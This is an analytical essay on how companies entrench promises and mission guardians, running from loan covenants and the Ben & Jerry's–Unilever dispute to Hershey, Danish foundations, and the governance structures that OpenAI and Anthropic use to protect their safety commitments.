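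The loan's interest rate gives outsiders some idea of how much the lender values the promise. A lower rate suggests that the lender wanted it, while a higher one suggests that the managers did. The size of the penalty limits how firmly the contract binds the company. In the earlier example, breaking the promise costs about $60 million, so a later board would still break it to gain $100 million. A company with plenty of cash could repay the loan at little cost, and the promise ends with the loan in any case.

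Whoever can waive the promise effectively controls it. A few banks can agree on a waiver fairly easily, as Amylin's did, while thousands of scattered bondholders can hardly negotiate at all. A promise to bondholders is therefore harder to abandon, but also harder to relax when circumstances change. The company may still be able to escape it by repaying the bonds early, which 96 per cent of the poison put bonds in Renjie and Xia's data allowed. Banks, for their part, get repeat business from managers, not shareholders, so they might refuse a waiver as a favour to the board or grant one when the managers want to escape a promise.

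Outsiders can watch for such favours only if they can see the contract. Listed American companies must file their important loan agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and researchers and shareholders' lawyers found the dead-hand terms in those filings. A privately held company generally has no such duty, so it could make a promise to a lender and later pay to be released from it without the public learning of either.

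## Guardians of a company's mission at Ben and Jerry's and Hershey

A bank enforces a loan because its own money is at stake, but usually nobody loses money when a company drops a promise it made for the public's benefit. Some companies have therefore appointed a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put the company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave this role to a board of independent directors in 2000, and the arrangement publicly broke down two decades later. Bodies that choose their own members control the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. These bodies have less reason to clash with investors because they rely on the companies' profits to fund their own missions.

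### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after the company went public in 1984. It paid livable wages, supported environmental causes and opposed the use of growth hormone in dairy cows. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the founders, as the largest shareholders, bore part of the cost of these causes. By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50 per cent from their peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $326 million in cash.

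To win the deal for Ben and Jerry's, Unilever promised to preserve the company's social mission. It became the only shareholder but accepted an 11-seat board on which it filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. Because Unilever owned all the shares, these directors lost nothing when a cause cost the company money.

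The arrangement had no end date. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief lawyer at the time, said this set the deal apart from other purchases of socially minded companies: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The independent directors quote him in a court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

The contracts divided the company's decisions between Unilever and the board.

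| Decision | Who held the power |
|---|---|
| Finance, operations and anything not assigned to the board | Unilever |
| Choosing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Managing staff and daily business | The chief executive |
| Preserving the social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block a decision that threatened the brand's integrity |
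| Charitable giving | The board |

Some decisions fell on both sides of this line, such as licensing the brand abroad, which is a commercial matter but also involves the trademark. The contracts allowed the mission to evolve only in ways consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which the articles of incorporation called progressive and nonpartisan. This left plenty of room for disagreement about which new causes qualified.

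### Two decades of private settlement

For about twenty years the directors and Unilever settled their differences in private. Ben & Jerry's released flavours in support of action on climate change and Barack Obama's presidency. The directors say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards excluding genetically modified ones. At times they considered suing Unilever for breaking the agreement.

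The Ben & Jerry's board had its clearest success in 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, given in its own lawsuit, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission, and Unilever gave way. In the 110 buyouts that Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita studied, directors who were free to protect employees obtained almost nothing for them. The Ben & Jerry's directors may have done better because they had an explicit responsibility for the mission and no shares to sell.

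### The dispute over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

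The announcement added that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, siding with Unilever, had included that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in some places while selling in others, so Ben & Jerry's could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel. They say that Unilever objected to the board's decision from the start, but the directors say that Unilever supported it at first.

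Politicians and investors reacted quickly. More than 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued both companies, and some of Unilever's investors filed a class action. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott.

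In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names for as long as he wished. Fortune (2022) reported that the Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. The directors argued that Unilever needed their consent to transfer these rights, while Unilever said it had the right to make the deal.

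They settled that December. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, though Unilever could refuse a group on reasonable grounds. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

### The end of the original board

The settlement held for less than two years. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and several statements on Gaza, including a call for a ceasefire. They said Unilever had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members individually. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the head of Unilever's ice cream business had warned the chief executive, David Stever, "You need to fix your board." The directors later alleged that Unilever had stopped a post critical of Donald Trump and had forced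 Stever out for cooperating with them.

Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily. An arbitrator had ruled in March 2024 that Unilever's refusal to fund Mittal's first choices for the donations was reasonable. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, saying that its trustees had resisted basic oversight. The directors say the audit behind this decision was a pretext and found no wrongdoing.

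In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as a new listed company, Magnum, and kept just under 20 per cent of it. According to the directors, Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within days Magnum changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. That disqualified Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's new code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January the only directors left were two linked to the parent company.

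The former directors say this amounted to an unlawful removal, because the merger agreement let only the independent directors initiate one. Magnum replies that the former directors had become "ineligible" and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and may sue on their own behalf over missed payments. A few days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen objected that the company had appointed the directors improperly and was undermining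 the mission's independence. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Mittal is separately suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and both companies want that suit dismissed. In September Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

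### A promise that the owner had to enforce against itself

A bank that lends to a company remains independent of it and can sue if the company breaks the loan contract. Unilever, however, made its promises to Ben & Jerry's and then bought it. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke its terms, but Unilever held every power at Ben & Jerry's that the contracts didn't give to the board.

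The directors argued that they must therefore be able to sue in the company's name, because otherwise their rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue. But he held that the contracts listed all of the board's powers and that suing on the company's behalf was not among them, according to Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*. The directors had a permanent mandate and a veto over important decisions, but their contracts gave them no clear way to defend either in court.

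The board and the foundation also depended on Unilever in practice. Unilever chose the chief executive, who managed the employees who ran the website, so the board could write a statement but couldn't publish it there. The foundation relied on the company for about $5 million a year. A guardian with its own money, its own staff and a clear right to sue would have been much harder to wear down.

### Guardians who do too much

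Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. A guardian earns nothing extra by pursuing the mission, while investors, founders, business partners and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but argue that guardians may also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals", because investors can't dismiss them for an expensive mistake. Rewarding guardians for success is also hard, because there is no agreed measure of benefit to society. Guardians may therefore both harm investors and defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk".

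A clause that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians would reduce this danger. Fried and Reiter recognise that it would also make guardians more likely to do too little.

The reasoning is plausible, and it gives a reason to doubt that removing self-interest is enough to make entrenchment safe. A guardian with no job or shares to protect may still misjudge a situation, and may have less reason than a shareholder to consider the downsides of a decision. The evidence on how often this happens is much weaker. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined outside investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit. They count two as failures, Ben & Jerry's and the AI developer OpenAI. Even if the three were a random sample, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent. Fried and Reiter may also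 have missed private companies whose guardians never quarrelled in public.

The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter say that the company's market value fell by almost $10 billion soon after the July 2021 announcement, but acknowledge that it published disappointing results around the same time. The article they cite for the fall, dated three days after the announcement, attributes a 6 per cent drop to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so that drop comes to about $9 billion. The results could account for nearly the whole loss.

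*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger loss of $20 to $26 billion over the following months, but share prices over a longer period also reflect more unrelated news. Neither figure is an abnormal return, so both include the effect of movements in the wider market. Gioino also reports that states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, but that is less than 1 per cent of Unilever's market value, and other investors bought those shares. The lawsuits and the time managers spent on the dispute were certainly costly, though probably far less than $10 billion.

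Fried and Reiter count the retirement of Unilever's chief executive, announced in September 2022, as part of the damage. The Reuters headline they cite links his departure to the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drug maker's consumer health business, and to the arrival of an activist investor. That investor, Peltz, had pressed Unilever over the boycott, but his fund generally looks for companies that perform badly, so the ice cream dispute can't have been his only reason for investing.

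The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission has more support. They wanted to end sales in the settlements, and Zinger instead gained a permanent right to sell there. But Unilever gave him that right over the directors' objections. If this broke Unilever's contract, the episode suggests that the guardians had too little power, not too much. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. A guardian who mainly wanted to dissociate the brand from the settlements might consider the outcome a partial success, since Zinger did not receive the English trademarks.

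Fried and Reiter also describe the directors as fully insulated from investors, yet Magnum emptied the independent seats within about two months of the separation. They reply that it is disputed whether Magnum acted legally, and that both sides had acted for more than four years as if the directors were unaccountable. The August ruling, which came after their paper, makes the directors' protection look even weaker, although the challenge to the eligibility rules continues.

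The paper discloses that Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Much of its account of the conflict relies on court filings, as does the directors' version. Neither account is neutral about who broke the agreement, but the general argument about guardians does not depend on who did.

### Hershey and the sale its trustees abandoned

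A charitable trust that supports the Milton Hershey School holds roughly 80 per cent of the votes at Hershey and can choose all the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did. But the trustees have a duty to keep the school funded, and they would breach it by appointing directors who gave up profits for another cause. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must put shareholders first. Fried and Reiter therefore see little risk of a severe conflict with investors.

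Trustees can still make choices that cost shareholders money. In 2002 the Hershey trust abandoned a planned sale of the company. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, is an event study of that episode. Such a study looks for abnormal stock returns when investors learn of a possible sale and again when the trust calls it off.

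Suppose a company is worth 100 under a trust's control and a buyer would pay 130. If investors think a sale is 50 per cent likely, the share price will rise to 115. When the trustees drop the plan to sell, it will fall back to 100. As with the Airgas rulings, the price change understates the full effect, since the fall is 15 and the difference in value is 30.

Fried and Reiter cite Klick and Sitkoff's study as showing that the trust's control of Hershey involves agency costs. In the example, the school loses along with the other shareholders, but the trustees lose nothing personally. By contrast, the chief executive who held 2 per cent of the shares and refused a similar offer gave up 0.6. A duty to earn money for a school therefore gives trustees a clear goal but no personal stake in reaching it.

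The share price also can't show how much of a buyer's gain would have come from better management and how much from losses to workers or suppliers, as Shleifer and Summers warned.

### Danish foundations that live on dividends

Foundations control many successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examine such ownership in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the company's directors, although outside investors in Denmark and the United States also own shares. The foundation's stated objectives are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, to support medical research and diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and to fund scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

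The foundation's control of Novo Nordisk deters takeover bids and makes it nearly impossible for an activist fund to replace the board. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026) that the company still maximises the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do, and that the foundation owns and controls it primarily for profit. If they are right, the threat of a takeover is not the only thing that keeps managers working hard.

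This is evidence that a company can be safe from takeovers and still pursue profit, if its controlling owner wants the income. It does not show that foundation ownership makes companies successful, because a founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a thriving company than a failing one, and a foundation whose company collapses has little left to control. The same selection problem affects the studies of companies that chose their own takeover defences.

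Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to pursue a social goal directly. Suppose a foundation that funds hospitals owns 30 per cent of a company, which is considering a new product that would earn 100 but cause 60 of harm to the public. The foundation would receive 30 and the other investors 70, so both would gain from going ahead. Investors therefore have little to fear from the foundation, but the public can't rely on it to stop the product.

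A foundation whose purpose is to prevent such harm would stop the product, which would cost the other investors 70 and the foundation 30 that it could have spent on its own causes. If the harm were only 20, the foundation might let the product go ahead for the sake of the dividends. Giving a guardian a share of the profits therefore makes it more cautious about imposing costs on investors, but also gives it a reason to tolerate some of the harm it exists to prevent.

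Novo Nordisk's record therefore gives little evidence of how a guardian would behave if its mission required giving up profitable products. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' decision on Israel put the mission in conflict with Unilever's commercial interests. The Danish foundation usually faces no such conflict, because higher profits pay for more research and hospital care.

Other companies have avoided the conflict by having no outside investors. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a trust created to protect the company's purpose, and the rest to a nonprofit. At the engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94 per cent of the shares but has no control rights, while a separate trust holds about 93 per cent of the votes. Guardians at such companies can give up profit without taking it from shareholders who invested for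 a return. But the owners first had to give away most or all of the company, and a business that needs to raise large sums from investors can't easily do the same.

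## What OpenAI and Anthropic have entrenched

The founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, could not give their companies away as Patagonia's owners did, because training advanced AI takes more money than they had. Both companies sold stakes to investors and then gave someone other than those investors power over the board. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. In July 2026 a Delaware court explained that directors of an ordinary corporation must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh it against other interests (Gadinis 2026).

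That duty doesn't specify how much profit directors should give up for safety, and by default shareholders still elect the directors. OpenAI therefore put a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, above its business. Anthropic gave the right to elect most of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Each company keeps its safety commitments in a separate policy, which is much easier to change.

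| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects and removes directors? | The Foundation, for every seat | The trust for four seats, a general shareholder vote for three |
| Who controls those choices? | The Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors | The trustees, who choose their own successors, and the founders, who have 50.1% of the general vote |
| Who can change these rules? | The board has to propose a change, and two state attorneys general hold commitments | Several parties together, starting with the board |
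| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive, unless the Foundation's safety committee steps in | The chief executive and the executive in charge of the safety policy, with board and trust approval in some cases |
| Who can change the safety policy? | The company, though the committee can demand stricter procedures | The board, which in February 2026 only had to consult the trust |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

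In November 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and no shareholder could vote the directors out. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

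OpenAI's directors had stronger legal protection than any staggered board provides, but it only protected them from being voted out. OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, many of whom held a financial stake and expected to sell part of it soon. The employees could therefore defeat the board by leaving.

The episode is weaker evidence about disputes over safety. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. We don't know whether the same employees would have revolted if the board had stopped the release of a dangerous model and explained why.

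The case fits Fried and Reiter's worry that guardians who answer to nobody will make expensive mistakes. It also fits the opposite worry, that guardians have too little power, because people with money at stake reversed the guardians' decision in less than a week.

### A foundation that appoints every director

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of the equity but appoints and removes every director. Because a Delaware board has to propose any charter amendment, the other investors can't change this arrangement without the support of directors the Foundation chose.

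OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed its restructuring. Under the agreement with California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The commitments also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. This requirement is closer to self-binding than a right to appoint directors is, because it limits how future directors may decide.

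OpenAI made these promises to officials who do not depend on it, whereas Unilever had to enforce its promises at Ben & Jerry's against itself. An attorney general can take OpenAI to court over a suspected breach, but only after learning of it and deciding that it is worth a lawsuit. The next attorney general may have different priorities.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, chief executive Sam Altman or somebody he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An approved model is released unless the Foundation's committee intervenes. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. In April 2025 it added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

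The Foundation's independence is also limited because many of its directors sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker the 2025 settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thinks directors on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

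The Foundation's 26 per cent stake creates a milder version of the same problem. Like the hospital foundation in the earlier example, the Foundation gives up money for its charitable work whenever it stops a profitable product.

### Anthropic's trust before the share sale

Anthropic described its trust publicly in 2023, when the trustees were due to gain their powers over the board in stages. It called the arrangement experimental and allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise over time, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. In late October 2026, days before the company filed to go public, the trust's terms were still secret, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

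The charter in force at that time was public, and loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. The trust's special share could be turned into an ordinary one only with the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares, and loops concluded that any way of ending the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trust could then try to stop the action through the directors it had elected.

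For a long time the trust had fewer directors on the board than it was entitled to. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees first made up a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board. A month later Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, so the trust's right to elect a majority did not give its directors a majority of votes. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom those directors were supposed to oversee, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.

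### The founders' share

Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and completed the sale of 1.127 billion of them two days later (Anthropic, 2026).

The seven founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9 per cent, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The trust elects and removes the other four through its own single share, called Class T. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form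 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describe these powers in almost identical words. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the same division of votes and seats from the final prospectus.

Filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven by itself. Trustees serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee veto an appointment, but it gives a founder early warning of any change in the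 trust's membership.

The founders' control no longer depends on how much of the company they own. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. They would then own about 2 per cent between them and still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away up to 98 per cent of their stake and keep a say in how the special share votes. In the earlier example of shares with ten votes each, the founder lost the majority when their stake fell to about 9 per cent of the company.

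By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, such a small stake should worry the other shareholders, who would bear 98 per cent of any loss the founders caused. But a founder who kept 48 million shares would still own almost $4 billion of stock at the offer price, and would lose about $40 million if a decision reduced the company's value by 1 per cent. That gives the founders a reason to avoid wasting money, but also to avoid an expensive pause.

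The public decides general questions only when the founders are divided. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their 50.1 per cent of the votes is split in the same ratio as the Class A votes. If 60 per cent of Class A votes favour a proposal, for example, it passes with 60 per cent of the total.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once too few founders remain. According to KSL, Anthropic's board will then become staggered. Staggering would add little protection as long as the trust elects four of seven directors, because a bidder who won every other seat would still be in a minority. It would matter much more if the trust also lost its share. Anthropic's rules would still require directors to follow the public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that share.

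### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees agree. The employees' power comes from Class E shares, which go to staff other than the founders and carry votes only on limited matters. If this reading is right, Anthropic has replaced an outside check on the trust with an inside one. Anthropic said in 2023 that ordinary stockholders had the power to end the trust, but it is less clear whether they kept it.

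The employees' vote could protect the trust from the founders or help the founders against the trust. Many people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and they may notice a broken promise before anyone outside does. But they also work for the managers whom the trust's directors oversee, and most of them benefit when the shares rise. At OpenAI in 2023, employees used their influence to bring back the chief executive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor. A researcher who leaves for another developer in protest therefore gives up this vote.

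Most outsiders can't enforce the trust's terms. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that a shareholder or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and keep that stake until the case ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. Such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars at the offer price, and nobody who first bought in the share sale could qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but they hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes.

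The voting trustees can enforce the agreement themselves, as can the company and the founders' holding company. This puts the trustees in a clearly better position than the Ben & Jerry's directors, who could not sue in the company's name. But if the trustees, managers and founders all agreed to ignore a term, nobody could enforce it on the public's behalf.

### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

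Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It tied required safeguards to what a model could do, and Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not implement the safeguards in time. Gadinis notes that two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months. The policy was never part of the charter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the trust, without a stockholder vote.

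In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version without the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that a single company could hardly achieve some of the safeguards needed for the most capable models. It offered to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of planned safety work, and said it would still consider delaying development if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

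Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign. Painter warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another weakness in the company's reasoning is that Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might not pause, and a promise to pause alone was needed only for that case. If their failure to pause releases Anthropic from the promise, the promise offered little protection.

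Anthropic can reply that it still holds back when it thinks it should. In spring 2026, after the revision, it withheld its most capable model, Mythos, from general release and gave access only to selected users. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that this meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But withholding a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than stopping the training of the next one, and the board remains free to release the model. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as a sign that Anthropic will slow its progress only as part of an industry-wide effort.

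The episode is an imperfect test because directors appointed by the trust did not become a majority until April, so they could not have blocked the February revision by themselves. The trustees may also have thought the revision was right. But the later majority does nothing to protect the policy's text. Under the rules in force in February, four of seven directors could have made the same change, even if the trust had elected all four.

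The current policy gives the trust a more definite role in one situation. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that rival systems pose the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. People outside management must then accept the reasoning that led Anthropic to drop its promise. This requirement is part of the policy itself, so it is only as hard to remove as the policy is to change.

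Moving a promise to pause into the charter might not make it last. The founders have a majority of the votes, so they and four directors could delete the clause unless the charter also required someone else's consent.

### Contracts that reward growth

Anthropic has bound itself much more firmly to its suppliers. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. For comparison, Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

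Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. If Anthropic's payments are spread evenly over the year, about $17 billion will fall due in 90 days. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could make those payments even with no revenue. Delaying one new model would cost less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones. For now, Anthropic can afford a short pause, but longer or repeated ones would be harder to reconcile with its other commitments.

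Some of its financing also depends on growth. Rijo reports that Google can tie part of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Like the lenders behind proxy puts, these suppliers have their own money at stake and can enforce their terms. Nobody has a comparable financial interest in enforcing the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zinner points out, however, that the fact that suppliers have these rights doesn't show that any has used them to pressure Anthropic.

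### What the entrenchment index misses

Neither company fits the entrenchment index well. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell left companies with dual-class shares out of their study because extra votes can protect managers more than any of the index's six provisions. Their approach would have excluded Anthropic from the sample.

If we score it anyway, Anthropic gets no point for a staggered board today but will get one after the founders' share lapses. The charter in force before the sale required supermajorities to convert the trust's share, which arguably counts as a limit on charter amendments. Anthropic filed severance terms with its other contracts, and those terms would add a point if they pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. A poison pill would add another. The total depends on the terms, but a low score is quite possible. Harrow Tools, the invented manufacturer, scored 3,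 yet a patient bidder could win control of its board in two annual elections. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every Class A share would not elect any directors unless the founders were divided.

OpenAI could have none of the six provisions and a bidder still couldn't take control of it. A staggered board would make no difference, since the Foundation can remove any director at any time, and a poison pill would be unnecessary because buying shares doesn't give anyone control of the board.

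The score also does not measure whether anything protects a company's safety policy. Anthropic's score would not have changed when it dropped the commitment to pause, nor would OpenAI's when it agreed that its directors would consider only the mission in safety decisions, although that agreement limits them more than most takeover defences do.

### How far to trust the guardians

John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust and explained it in *The Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They argued that a public benefit corporation gives directors permission to consider the public but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. The trust was meant to change this by making a majority of directors answer to people with no financial interest in the company. The 110 buyouts under constituency statutes, which gave directors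 the same kind of permission, support their argument. It is harder to say whether the trust is a good solution, because for most of its existence it had not elected a majority of the board.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that structures like these are unlikely to withstand pressure for profit, because a developer depends on people and companies with great informal power, such as its leading researchers and the companies that supply its money and computing capacity. Altman's return is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic's contracts with suppliers also support it, though none of these suppliers is known to have forced the company to abandon a safety measure.

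Roberto Tallarita, who studied the buyouts with Bebchuk and Kastiel, drew a similar lesson from OpenAI in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). Tallarita warned against relying on inventive legal structures to keep profit from overriding safety. Fried and Reiter share the concern about profit, but they also warn about guardians who do too much. That is a reason to keep some way of overruling the trustees, such as the supermajority of stockholders that Anthropic described in 2023. Giving a similar power to founders and employees would protect outside investors less, because founders and employees might share the trustees' mistakes.

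The choice of trustees matters as much as their powers. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, and pointed out that the founders helped select the first ones. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other three are Richard Fontaine, who heads a think tank on national security, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees need to know when a director is accepting a weak safety argument, but they don't need to be able to test a model themselves, since their main job is to choose directors.

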